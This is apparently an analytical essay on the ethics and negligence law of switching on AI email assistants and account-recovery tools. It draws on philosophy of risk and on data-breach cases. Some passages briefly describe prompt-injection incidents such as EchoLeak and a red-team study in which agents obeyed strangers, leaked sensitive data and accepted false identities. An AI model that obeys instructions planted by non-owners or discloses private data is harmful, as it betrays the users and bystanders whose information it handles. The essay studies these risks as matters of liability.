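**Notice to the victims** should start with an automatic message at the time of the change, when the owner can still act. Meta's fuller explanation to Instagram users came at least twelve days after the company says it found the flaw, which was too late to prevent damage, though it could help people look for it. A useful notice lists the data the intruder could see and for how long, so victims know whether to replace a passport or just change a password.

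Telling bystanders is harder, though sometimes easier than it seems. An email company may know nothing about a stranger except an email address. But people who exchange private messages on Instagram all have accounts there, so Meta could have told them that an intruder might have read what they wrote to a hijacked account. Some would have worried for nothing, because Meta didn't know which messages the intruders had opened. Others might have remembered sending a friend their home address or a bank card number, and could have taken precautions.

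## Is it wrong to impose a security risk on people without asking them?

Even a careful company can't remove every risk from an AI feature, and some of the people who bear the remaining risk never agreed to it. That alone can't make the feature wrong, because everybody imposes risks on strangers without asking. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and a faulty stove may set fire to the flat next door. If people needed consent for every risk they impose, nobody could drive or cook. Philosophers, including Holm (2016) in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, call this the *problem of paralysis*. But if consent never mattered, a company would be free to risk other people's savings and private letters whenever it expected to make a profit.

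### How small must a risk be?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked philosophers who believe in natural rights "how slight a probability" of harming someone violates her rights, if actually harming her does.

One answer is that a risk violates someone's rights only if its expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a set limit. Suppose an email assistant gives each customer a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £5,000 in a year. The expected harm is 50 pence, so with a limit of £1 the company has violated nobody's rights. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a thief who takes 50 pence has violated them even though the harm is below the limit. Lowering the limit to a penny would make the theft count as a violation, but it would also rule out the assistant and much of ordinary life.

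Nozick found no principled place for the limit. He described three policies a society could adopt towards a risky action:

- Forbid it, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
- Allow it if whoever takes the risk compensates the people it actually harms.
- Allow it if whoever takes the risk compensates everyone exposed to it, harmed or not.

Paying everyone may be the fairest policy, but calculating and sending payments of about 50 pence to each of a million customers could cost more than the payments themselves. Paying only the victims is much more practical. However, an attack on an email assistant like EchoLeak leaves few traces, and victims who don't know about the theft can't claim.

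Nozick also held that people may act first and compensate later only if getting consent beforehand is impossible or very costly, and only if others would not fear the act even if they knew they would be fully compensated. He mentions that people may fear humiliation and embarrassment in this way, and many would feel the same about a stranger reading their letters.

In the email example, asking the customer would cost the company almost nothing, while asking everyone who has written to her would cost a great deal. Under Nozick's condition about cost, the company may therefore have an excuse for not asking her brother, whose passport scan is in her mailbox, but it has none for not asking her.

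Another puzzle is how to judge a permissible risk that ends in harm. In "Imposing Risks" (in *Rights, restitution, and risk*, Thomson, 1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she was allowed to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. Critics reply that both can't be true, because she caused the death by turning on the stove. If Thomson is right, a company can be entitled to launch a carefully built assistant even though it ought not to have caused the customer to lose her bank statements. That would explain why it might owe her something even if the launch was no mistake.

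### Adding up benefits and harms

On the simplest theory, the company should do whatever has the best expected result for everyone combined. Suppose it has a million customers and switches the assistant on for all of them. They save time worth £5 million a year and lose £1 million to thieves, a net gain of £4 million. If the company asks first, 300,000 customers turn the assistant on. They are the keenest users, so they still save time worth £3 million, while losses to theft fall in proportion to the number of users, to £300,000. The net gain is then only £2.7 million, so on this theory the company should switch the assistant on by default.

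Asking becomes better than the default if the other 700,000 customers would hardly use the assistant. If they would gain only £500,000 between them, the default produces a net benefit of £2.5 million, which is less than asking produces. In this calculation, consent is useful only because the people who say yes are likely to be those who benefit most.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, grants that maximising expected benefit is a fairly safe way to get good results over many similar decisions, because luck evens out. It evens out across road accidents and across separate thefts from individual mailboxes, but it would not if a single flaw exposed every mailbox at once.

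Hansson's more serious objection is that the method ignores who gains and who loses. For example, a factory has a gas leak that a repairman could fix, with a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so the method favours sending him in. He argues that a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman in because it would be unfair to him.

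The risks from an email assistant are far smaller and more widely spread. But the same kind of unfairness can arise, because the £5 million in the example goes to customers, while part of the losses may fall on people like the brother, who get nothing from the assistant. Anyone who cares about that needs a theory that keeps track of individuals. (Negligence law has its own way of weighing costs and harms, the Hand formula.)

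### Justifying the risk to each person

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person's objection counts separately, so a million people's small conveniences can't add up to outweigh one person's grave harm.

In a passage from *What We Owe to Each Other*, reproduced in the online discussion *Risks and impositions*, Scanlon considers a principle that lets risky projects go ahead if people take a certain level of care. Someone who is seriously injured despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject this principle, but the people who benefit from such projects may have good reason to reject a stricter one.

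Contractualists disagree about whether to compare these objections before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand (*ex ante*), the email customer weighs a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £5,000 against the time she will save, and she may well have no strong objection. Afterwards (*ex post*), one customer has lost £5,000 and the others have saved a few minutes a day. Her objection to the assistant is far stronger than any objection the others would have to doing without it. However, *ex post* reasoning could also rule out email itself, since some people lose their savings to ordinary phishing.

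*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends a version of the ex ante view that includes a further test. Roughly, someone who carries out a plan in stages must be able to justify each stage when it comes. Suppose a company launches a recovery tool that looks safe for everyone, then learns two weeks later that thieves are targeting accounts with short usernames. The owners of those accounts now face a much higher risk than other people. The company can't rely on the justification it had at launch and must be able to justify to those owners its decision to keep the tool on.

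The ex ante view has trouble explaining what the company owes victims. Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the view can't show that victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the company could justify the risk to a customer beforehand, she seems to have no complaint when it harms her. This is a serious drawback because Endörfer also thinks compensation is likely to be essential to any compromise that allows such practices to continue.

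Other contractualists have tried to defend the ex post view. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that it is still viable. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live with. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) gives priority to objections that an actual person definitely has over those that nobody may turn out to have. On that view, a company that has a list of hijacked accounts should help their owners before it fixes a flaw that might harm somebody next year, even if the expected losses are equal.

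Both sides can agree on many precautions. For example, if limiting the assistant to recent mail makes little difference to the customer, her brother could reasonably reject a design that left his old passport scan exposed to make search slightly better.

### Who runs the risk and who benefits?

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) compares the risks people impose on each other. Two aeroplanes flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither owner owes the other compensation for a collision unless someone was negligent. But a plane also endangers the people living below it, who don't endanger it. If the plane crashes into a house, the plane's owner should pay even if everyone took reasonable care.

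One approach holds that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Fletcher called it Kantian, in contrast to the utilitarian weighing of costs and benefits. He doesn't conclude that unequal risks must stop. In a 1910 case he uses, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm. Putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but the court still awarded the dock's owner $500 for the damage the ship did.

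The brother is like the homeowner under the flight path. His plain email account doesn't endanger the company that runs his sister's assistant, so he has a claim to compensation if a thief gets his passport through the assistant. His sister also has a claim, because she doesn't expose the company to any comparable danger.

Fletcher does excuse people who couldn't have known about a risk. In another of his cases, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court held that the company couldn't have been expected to foresee this. An email company might once have said it couldn't foresee the risk of planted instructions, but it can hardly say so after EchoLeak.

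Fletcher judges some risks by what is normal in the community, which creates a problem when companies turn on AI features by default. He notes that a reservoir threatening a neighbour's mine is an unusual danger in coal country, but would be an ordinary one among mills that all have reservoirs. If email companies enrol nearly everyone, customers will expose each other's emails about equally through their assistants, and the danger will start to look normal. A company could then say that it only supplies what everybody uses, and this defence would seem stronger the more people it had enrolled without asking. Companies shouldn't be able to justify a default by the number of people they have enrolled in it.

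In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2014) rejects Fletcher's principle and argues that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it. His view gives a more convincing result in this case. The company could have limited what the assistant reads, and it profits from the feature. The brother could have avoided the risk only by not sending the scan, and he gains nothing from the feature. A customer who read a clear warning and kept the assistant for its benefits has a weaker claim than the brother.

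Hansson also cares about who benefits, but he looks at more than one risk at a time. He starts from a right not to have others expose one to risk, then asks what could override it:

1. If a greater benefit to anybody were enough, the company could expose the brother for his sister's convenience.
2. If he had to benefit from each risk himself, he could stop strangers from driving through his town.
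3. If he only had to benefit from the whole system of shared risks, people could exchange them. One man might live near a factory whose products he never uses, while its customers live near the factory that makes his.
4. But such a system could give one class safe lives and another class dangerous jobs, leaving the workers only slightly better off than without any society at all.

Hansson therefore requires each risk to be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage." A useful, well-protected assistant could meet this condition for the email customer. The condition is harder to meet for her brother, though he does benefit from other software that reads her mail. A spam filter, for example, may stop a thief from taking over her account and writing to him in her name. The company still has to show that he gets a fair share of the benefits.

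The rule also counts against the reported arrangement in Windows 11, where large organisations can remove the new Settings agent but home users can't. Microsoft could defend this difference only if the permission requests protected home users equally well.

### Is it wrong if nobody gets hurt?

Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. The stranger never finds out. Most people would say the man has wronged him, though explaining how is surprisingly hard.

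In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that risks can reduce a person's autonomy even when they cause no material harm. Autonomy depends on having options, and a risk can remove one, just as a trap on a path takes away a safe route whether or not anyone steps in it. He adds that not every risk matters in this way, since a trap in a remote forest doesn't affect someone living in a city.

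For years, the brother could email his sister a document and expect only her to use it. If an attacker can steer her assistant, this option is less safe than he thinks, even if no one ever attacks. A company therefore can't dismiss every complaint by saying it knows of no victims. But if the assistant has little access to his messages, or attacks rarely work, the danger is more like the trap in the forest.

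Smith's *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. A harm is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. When a careful driver hits someone, there is usually such an explanation, such as brake failure. But when a revolver fires in Russian roulette, no special explanation is needed, even if the gun has a thousand chambers.

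This helps explain why Meta's recovery tool seems worse than its failure rate alone would suggest. The tool sent links to whatever address it was given, so no special explanation was needed when a stranger asked for a link to someone's account and received it. Prompt injection against a well-defended assistant is harder to classify, because most attempts fail but models are known to follow injected instructions sometimes.

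### What consent can do

Most of these disputes would disappear if everyone had agreed to the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that in medicine, a single patient can veto some treatments against the will of many expert doctors. Asveld's *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (2006) identifies scale as one of the clearest differences between medicine and technology, because a doctor typically treats one patient at a time. Hansson writes that giving everyone in a town a veto over everyone else's car and coal fire would create "a society of stalemates."

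The company can easily give the email customer a veto over her own assistant, since her refusal doesn't take anything away from other people. But if everyone who had ever sent her a message also had a veto, any one of them, including her brother, could deprive her of a tool she wants.

Customers can consent to the risk of an attack even though the company doesn't know how likely one is. Hansson points out that people almost never know the exact probabilities when they make decisions, so if consent required them, people could agree to hardly anything. A patient can agree to take an experimental drug with unknown side effects, provided the doctor tells her they are unknown.

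The company therefore has to admit what it doesn't know. According to a review in Jotwell, Oberdiek's later book argues that people have a moral duty to describe the risks they impose in a way they can justify to others. A company that hasn't looked for attacks shouldn't call them "rare". It could say that researchers have repeatedly extracted private data from such assistants, that it knows of no thefts from customers, and that it might not notice every theft.

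Such consent still has limits. A patient who accepts unknown side effects hasn't agreed to let the surgeon skip washing his hands. Likewise, a customer who accepts that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection hasn't agreed to let the company leave out an identity check.

It also matters whether the company could repair the harm afterwards. Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to risk more reparable harm than one could realistically repair. A company can restore a stolen username, but its staff may be unable to restore ten thousand at once. It might therefore be justified in launching an AI tool for a hundred accounts but not for ten thousand.

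Customers who leave a feature on after a company sends them a clear notice have not necessarily agreed to it, because many won't read the notice and people often keep whatever setting they find. Silence can mean agreement when, for example, the chair of a meeting asks for objections, since everybody present has heard the question and can easily speak up. Customers who later turn the feature off also can't get back letters that have already been stolen.

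The company can come closer to asking if it announces the assistant a month before giving it access to the customer's mail and includes a "No thanks" button. Even then, ignoring the announcement doesn't show that she agreed. A better defence is that the risk is small, she benefits and she can easily leave. Those reasons may justify turning on a low-risk feature by default. The company should use them to argue that the default treats her fairly instead of claiming that she consented.

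Asking people for consent isn't always useful. An account holder who agrees in advance to let an AI reset her password has agreed only to resets she requests herself. Her consent doesn't cover a stranger's request, so it can't replace an identity check.

Bystanders are even harder to ask, so a company might try to work out what they would agree to. Hansson warns that people don't all follow the same rule under uncertainty. A cautious correspondent might reject every assistant that can read his letters, while a relaxed one might accept nearly all of them. The company therefore can't decide whether to launch by imagining their consent. Imagining it can still help with the design, because neither correspondent has a reason to want the assistant to reach more of his old letters than it needs.

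### The comparison with security updates

Deployers can make the strong reply that security updates also impose risks on people without asking them. A faulty update can crash a computer or create a new vulnerability. Yet when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, it changed the software on its own servers without asking each customer, and hardly anyone would want it to have waited.

Keeping the old system is risky too. Before AI tools handled account support, thieves were talking human staff into handing over accounts, and the owners could wait weeks to get them back. If a company waits for everyone's permission to improve the system, it leaves people exposed to risks they never agreed to either.

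This reply shows that companies may sometimes change people's risks without asking. Whether it also justifies a default-on email assistant depends on how similar the two cases are.

A security update mainly protects the people who bear its risk. On an ex ante view, the company can justify it to each customer because it lowers her own risk of losing data. The update can also be justified on an ex post view, because some people may lose files if it goes wrong, but others would have lost theirs to thieves without it. With an assistant that only saves time, the company has to weigh the theft of one person's letters against a few minutes saved for other people.

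Asking users to approve a security update can also be dangerous. If Microsoft had described EchoLeak to every customer and waited for answers, criminals could have used the flaw in the meantime. In Nozick's terms, that danger is a very high cost of getting consent. By contrast, a company can spend a month asking who wants email summaries without making anyone less safe.

Refusing an update can endanger other people, since criminals may use an unprotected computer to attack other computers. On Fletcher's view, its owner could then be the one imposing the unequal risk. Someone who declines an email assistant, however, imposes no extra risk on anyone and, if anything, makes her correspondents' emails safer.

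For Hansson, a reliable update system is a good example of shared risks that work to everyone's advantage, as long as the company repairs its mistakes and doesn't leave some groups less protected. Someone who maximises expected benefit would accept the comparison most readily, because they would need only figures showing that the new feature does more good than both the old system and an opt-in version. Nobody has published such figures for email assistants.

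Some AI features are much more like updates than others. A program that can only read incoming mail and add phishing warnings protects the customer and gives an attacker no obvious way to take data out. A company could switch that on for everyone and ask separately about an assistant that searches old mail and writes replies. Account recovery is also a good candidate for switching on without asking, because people who are locked out need help and can't turn the tool on themselves. Meta's tool might have qualified if it had compared the email addresses, but without that check it made the old problem worse for thousands of people.

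### Where the theories agree and divide

| View | May a company switch on an email assistant without asking? | What does it owe victims? |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest expected benefit | Yes, if the total result is better than with opt-in | Compensation, if paying it does more good than harm |
| Nozick | Only if asking is impossible or very costly, and people wouldn't fear the risk anyway | Compensation |
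| Contractualism, judged beforehand | Yes, if it can justify each person's prospects to them | Difficult to explain |
| Contractualism, judged afterwards | Only with enough care | Easier to explain, since their actual losses count |
| Fletcher | Usually, since he would rather make it pay than stop it | Compensation for unequal risks, unless it has an excuse |
| Hansson | Only within a fair system that benefits each person exposed | Depends on what a fair share requires |
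| Oberdiek | Only if it can justify the risk, even if no harm follows | A justification, even to people who escape harm |

None of these views requires consent for every risk, but under all of them a company has no good excuse for a serious danger it could have removed with very little effort or expense. Meta could have compared two email addresses without making the tool worse for anyone who still had access to their email, so the owners of the hijacked accounts have a complaint under almost any theory.

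The main disagreement about the email customer is whether her choice matters in itself. On Nozick's view, the company has little excuse for not asking her, since it can easily do so. Someone who counts only benefits and harms would skip asking whenever the default produced a better overall result. Hansson and the contractualists could accept a default that was fair to her, but a company that could easily have asked will find it harder to show that its default was fair.

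The theories disagree most about her brother. If only the total matters, the product's usefulness can outweigh his small risk. Hansson asks what the brother gets in return for bearing it, and Fletcher would at least require somebody to compensate him if a thief takes his passport. An ex ante contractualist may accept the risk beforehand and then have little to say to him if the theft happens. That seems the least satisfactory answer, because he had no say in the risk, did not benefit from it and could not turn the feature off.

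## When is a deployer negligent if a criminal exploits its AI feature?

If a thief copies the brother's passport scan from his sister's mailbox, the thief owes him compensation on almost any view, but victims of hacking rarely find out who did it. They sue the company whose system let the thief in, usually for negligence. In the US, each state's judges have developed this law case by case. A victim generally has to establish four things:

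- Duty: the company had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people like the victim.
- Breach: it took less care than was reasonable.
- Causation: its carelessness led to the harm, and the connection was close enough to hold it responsible.
- Harm: the victim suffered a kind of loss for which the court awards damages.

### Did the company create the risk?

People generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals, but they may have one if they made the crime easier. Someone who sees a burglar climbing through a neighbour's window can legally walk on, but may be liable if they had earlier removed the lock.

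The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises US case law in "restatements", which courts can choose to follow. Under section 7(a) of its Restatement (Third) of Torts, quoted in Tort Report (2009), people ordinarily owe reasonable care when their conduct "creates a risk of physical harm". According to the heading of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d.) (Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm) § 37*, people have no duty of care for risks they did not create. There are exceptions to this second rule, for example for some special relationships.

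A deployer can argue that the criminal created the risk and that the deployer only failed to stop him. UPMC, a hospital group, made this argument in *Dittman v. UPMC*, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in November 2018. Hackers had stolen the names, Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details of 62,000 current and former employees, and thieves had used them to file false tax returns. The employees said that UPMC had required them to provide this information and then kept it on an internet-connected system without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks.

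UPMC replied that it had merely possessed the data. The court disagreed, holding that collecting the data and storing it this way was "affirmative conduct" that created the risk of a breach. UPMC therefore owed its employees a duty of reasonable care. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2019), no state supreme court had previously recognised such a duty except for patient information. The court had to assume that the employees' allegations were true, so it decided only that they could sue, not that UPMC had been careless.

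If storing data with weak security creates a risk, adding an AI feature that can read or change accounts does so even more clearly. A company whose own assistant sends the contents of a user's mailbox to a stranger can hardly claim that it merely failed to rescue the user. Its failure to prevent the leak is part of how it ran the feature, just as a driver's failure to brake for a pedestrian is part of how he drove.

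Account recovery is less straightforward, because thieves were already talking human support staff into handing over accounts. If an AI tool replaces those staff and lets in fewer thieves, the company has a good argument that it took enough care. But the improvement is a poor argument that the company had no duty to take care, because the staff worked for it too and their mistakes were also part of its conduct.

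Much depends on what it means to "create" a risk. Discussing a draft of the Restatement, Stapleton (2009) warned in *The Restatement's Risk Architecture* that a judge might think anyone whose conduct was a factual cause of harm had necessarily created the risk. On that reading, an email company would create a risk just by delivering an ordinary phishing message. On a narrower reading, it would create a risk only if it gave criminals an opportunity they would not otherwise have had. An AI feature that acts on instructions from strangers creates a risk on either reading.

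A bigger obstacle is that section 7(a) covers only physical harm. It would apply if someone got hurt when a calendar invitation made Gemini turn on a boiler, but most victims of an account takeover lose money, private information or a username. The Pennsylvania judges relied on an older restatement, whose relevant passage refers to an unreasonable risk of "harm" in general.

It is also uncertain whether bystanders can rely on *Dittman*. The principle the court applied protects "others", which could include the brother. But the ruling concerned employees whose employer had demanded their data, and the brother never gave the email company anything.

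He might get more help from a case against the maker of Snapchat. A driver allegedly using the app's speed-recording feature had hit another car, whose driver wasn't using the app. The Georgia Supreme Court (2022) held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design against foreseeable risks, with no blanket exception for wrongful use by a third party. The injured driver's situation is close to the brother's, except that the driver's injuries were physical.

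### Courts that have refused

Many courts reject negligence claims when the victim has lost only money, because the *economic loss rule* generally limits these claims to injury to people or property and the financial losses that follow from it. Business groups told the Pennsylvania court that most states apply the rule broadly, but the court held that victims can recover purely financial losses if the company broke a duty that exists independently of any contract.

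The Oregon Court of Appeals reached the opposite conclusion in *Eldred v. Oregon Anesthesiology Group* (2026). Hackers had got through a medical practice's firewall and reached the data of at least 750,000 patients. One patient, Parke Eldred, said the hackers had used his debit account for fraudulent purchases and that the practice had taken about five months to disclose the breach.

Eldred argued that the patients were a limited group and that the harm was exactly what one would expect from a data breach. The judges replied that foreseeability alone isn't enough, because relying on it could lead to "unbounded litigation". They followed their 2010 decision in a case in which a thief stole unencrypted records of some 365,000 patients from an employee's car. Eldred also couldn't base a duty on the state's data protection statute or the Federal Trade Commission Act.

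In Oregon, a victim like Eldred needs something more, such as a *special relationship*. One kind arises when a person has authorised someone else to exercise independent judgment on her behalf. A customer who turns on an AI agent to run her inbox could argue that she has given the company this authority. A user enrolled by default would find that harder to argue, and a bystander could not argue it at all. The people who never chose the feature might therefore have the weakest claim, though no court seems to have decided the point.

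Georgia's courts have moved in both directions. A 2019 case concerned a state employee who had emailed about 1,000 people a spreadsheet with the names and Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 others. The Georgia Supreme Court dismissed the claim, JD Supra reports, holding that no one owes a general duty "to all the world" not to create unreasonable risks. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Dittman*, because sending the spreadsheet was clearly affirmative conduct. But a footnote left open the possibility of a duty in some other case.

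In October 2025, a lower Georgia court ruled on a data breach suit concerning more than 79,000 patients and employees of a urology practice (Bloomberg Law, *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal*, 2025). It held that they had sufficiently alleged a duty because the breach was foreseeable. The court drew on an earlier federal ruling about employees' data, according to *Emerging issues in data breach litigation* (Berlinger and Cole, 2025). In Georgia, people who entrusted their data to the defendant now have a much better chance in such suits, but the brother did not entrust his data to the email company.

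*Dougherty v. Bojangles Rests., Inc*, decided by the North Carolina Business Court in June 2026, is closer to *Dittman*. The court let former employees of a restaurant chain sue over a hack, on the principle that anyone who begins an "active course of conduct" must take ordinary care to protect others from harm. It also recognised a duty to tell victims about a breach within a reasonable time. The breach ended in March 2024, and the company started notifying people that November.

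In England, negligence law offers victims of a hack even less. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers attacked the company behind the electronics shops Currys PC World and Dixons Travel. The High Court rejected a customer's negligence claim, partly because data protection law already imposed duties on the company and partly because distress short of a psychiatric illness doesn't count as damage in negligence. The judge also rejected a claim for misuse of private information, reasoning that someone who leaves a window open for a burglar has not misused the bank statements the burglar steals. That comparison would fit less well if the company's own AI agent sent out the statements.

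### How much care is enough?

If the company has a duty, the next issue is whether it took reasonable care. The best-known test comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee responsible for it was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping him on board (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Under this *Hand formula*, as LSD.Law's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* summarises it, omitting a precaution is negligent if B < PL.

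Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one economists now use in his name. The modern version compares the cost of each additional precaution with the harm it prevents.

In a hypothetical example, a company with 100 million users adds an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts and can change account settings, including passwords. Each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being taken over through the assistant, and each takeover costs the victim $300. The expected harm is therefore 10,000 victims and $3 million in losses a year.

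Suppose the company asks first, and 20 million people turn the assistant on. The assistant can't access the other 80 million accounts, so the expected harm falls by $2.4 million, to $600,000. But if the assistant would have saved each of those 80 million people time worth 50 cents a year, they lose $40 million in total. On these numbers, switching the feature on by default is not negligent. That would hold for any average benefit above 3 cents a year.

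An identity check produces the opposite result. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to run and stops 90% of takeovers, avoiding $2.7 million of harm. It also delays 50,000 honest users at a cost of $10 each, or $500,000. The check would avoid nearly four times as much harm as its total cost of $700,000, so the company is negligent if it leaves the check out.

A victim's lawyer can choose which missing precaution to base the claim on and doesn't have to challenge the decision to turn the feature on by default. For example, if 30 million users have never opened the assistant, blocking it from their accounts would avoid $900,000 of harm and might cost only $100,000.

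| Precaution (invented figures) | Yearly harm avoided | Yearly cost | Negligent to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before switching on | $2.4 million | $40 million in lost benefit | No |
| Identity check | $2.7 million | $700,000 | Yes |
| Blocking it from accounts that never use it | $900,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

The last two answers depend on each other. Once the identity check is running, only $300,000 of expected harm remains. Blocking the assistant from unused accounts would still cost $100,000 but would avoid only $90,000 of that harm, so omitting the block would no longer be negligent. A company with good basic safeguards can therefore defend its default more easily.

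The result depends on the probability of an attack, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the chance of a takeover were 1 in 500, the expected harm would be $60 million. Asking first would avoid $48 million of that harm, more than the $40 million benefit, so the default would fail the test. Outsiders can't rule out such a probability for a new feature while companies don't publish how many attacks succeed.

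A company can also easily leave people out of the calculation. If each takeover exposed ten of the victim's correspondents to an average loss of $20 each, that would add $2 million of harm, which a company counting only its own users would miss. Even a correct total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. An average loss of $300 might mean that most victims lost almost nothing and one in a hundred lost $30,000. Putting a dollar value on a stranger reading someone's messages is largely guesswork, and the calculation gives no weight to the fact that the user was never asked whether she wanted the feature.

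Judges usually tell juries to decide what a reasonable person would have done, so juries don't have to do this calculation. They can also consider security guidelines and industry practice. NIST had already published guidance on where to send recovery codes, so the trial judge's objection in *Dittman*, that there were no generally accepted standards for protecting data, is weak for account recovery. Breaking a guideline doesn't prove negligence, but it makes it harder for a company to say that nobody could have known what to do.

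### Does the criminal's act break the chain?

The victim must also show that the loss would not have happened without the company's carelessness. This is fairly easy if the company never compared two email addresses, because comparing them would have stopped the reset link. It is harder if an email company left out a filter that the attacker's message would have got past anyway, even if leaving it out was careless.

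The company can then argue that the crime was a *superseding cause*, meaning that the criminal's free choice broke the causal link between the company's carelessness and the harm. Under the rule the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied, a crime is a superseding cause unless the company realised, or should have realised, that it was creating an opportunity somebody was likely to use. It isn't enough that the company could have imagined the crime.

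The court relied on an earlier case about a fire in a run-down building that spread to a neighbour's property. The building's condition attracted trespassers who might start a fire, so fire was one of the risks its owner had created. The judges treated the theft of poorly protected data the same way. They distinguished it from a case in which a landlord had no general duty to protect tenants from criminals, because the landlord's conduct hadn't created the danger.

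This reasoning is very persuasive for an identity check. The check exists to stop people who lie about who they are. If their lies broke the chain of causation, no company could be liable for leaving the check out.

Negligence is harder to show for prompt injection, because the company must have been able to foresee the danger when it acted. Since EchoLeak, that is no longer very hard to show for email assistants. The company doesn't need to have predicted the attack's exact wording or route. In North Carolina, it is enough that a company using reasonable care might have foreseen that some injury would result.

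In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and memory. Some agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or fell for a false identity. The agents had far more freedom than a careful company would allow, including unrestricted access to the command line, so the results don't show how common these failures are in commercial products. They do make this type of danger foreseeable.

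Courts usually let a jury decide whether a company was negligent. In *Georgia CVS Pharmacy, LLC v. Carmichael*, a case about violent crime on business premises, the Georgia Supreme Court held that all the circumstances count when deciding whether a crime was foreseeable. For an AI feature, these could include published attacks, user complaints and warnings from the company's own engineers.

Some crimes would still break the chain of causation between the deployer's conduct and the harm. For example, an intruder might read in a hijacked mailbox that the owner is on holiday and set fire to her house. Arson, unlike fraud, is not an ordinary result of letting a stranger into someone's mail.

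### Proving the loss

Even a victim of an obvious failure may have trouble proving a loss. In the case of the records stolen from the car, the Oregon Supreme Court held in 2012 that the threat of future harm isn't enough for a negligence claim. In February 2026, a federal judge in Michigan dismissed employees' negligence claims because the employees had not adequately described their damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grede Holdings Beats Employees’ Lawsuit Over 2025 Data Breach* (2026).

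The North Carolina court was more generous. Only one of the nine former employees reported a fraudulent charge, for $80, which had appeared on his debit card around the time of the hack. Others described time spent watching their accounts, anxiety, and a loss in the value of their personal data. That was enough to let the claim continue, though they still have to prove it. (Federal courts also have a separate requirement, called standing.)

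The owner of a hijacked Instagram account should be able to prove what happened fairly easily, since Meta's records can show when somebody reset the password. The brother would struggle to prove where a criminal got his passport scan. If someone uses it to open a bank account two years later, it might have come from his sister's mailbox, a hotel or a car rental firm. The source is even harder to prove if the attack left few traces.

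### The victim without two-factor authentication

If the Instagram victims sued for negligence, Meta could argue that each of them was also careless for not using two-factor authentication. In most states, a jury can reduce a victim's damages by her share of the fault. If it found her 10% responsible for a $300 loss, she would get $270. In North Carolina and a few other places, a careless victim usually gets nothing.

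The Hand formula applies to her as well. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand used it to judge the carelessness of the barge's owner, one of the parties seeking damages. With the invented figures above, her expected loss from the faulty assistant is 3 cents a year (1 in 10,000 times $300). The time she would spend setting up a second login check and using it for a year is worth more than that, so this risk alone wouldn't make her careless for skipping it.

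But two-factor authentication also protects her from people who steal or guess her password. If that happened to one user in 50 each year, with the same loss, her expected loss would rise by $6. The precaution might then be worth the trouble, and leaving it out might count as careless.

A jury would have to decide whether that carelessness should count against her. Meta could argue that two-factor authentication is meant to stop people like the intruders, who have the password but don't own the account. She could answer that she never accepted the risk of Meta giving someone else a new password, and her argument seems stronger. A company that knows millions of its users haven't set up two-factor authentication has to design its recovery tool for them too, and the check Meta left out would have protected all of them.

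A bystander is in a stronger position. The brother had no control over his sister's login settings, so reducing his compensation because she hadn't changed them would be unfair.

### Developer, deployer, business customer and user

When several parties contributed to the harm, courts can divide the blame among them. Shapira and colleagues distinguish between the model's supplier, which influences an agent through training and built-in limits, and the owner, who influences it through instructions and permissions. With a commercial email assistant, the deployer makes many of the owner's decisions, and a business customer or user may make the rest.

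Suppose one firm develops a model, a second builds it into office software as an assistant, and an accounting firm buys that software for its staff. A stranger's email then causes the assistant to send out clients' tax records.

The model developer deserves part of the blame if it hid a weakness or said the model was safe for a job it knew was dangerous. If it warned that the model sometimes follows planted instructions, most of the responsibility passes to the deployer, which decided what the model could reach and do. The accounting firm would be partly to blame if it had given the assistant access to every client's file when each employee needed only a few. But if no setting could have prevented the attack, as Ravia said of EchoLeak, the firm's main decision was to trust the product. An employee who asked an ordinary question did nothing wrong.

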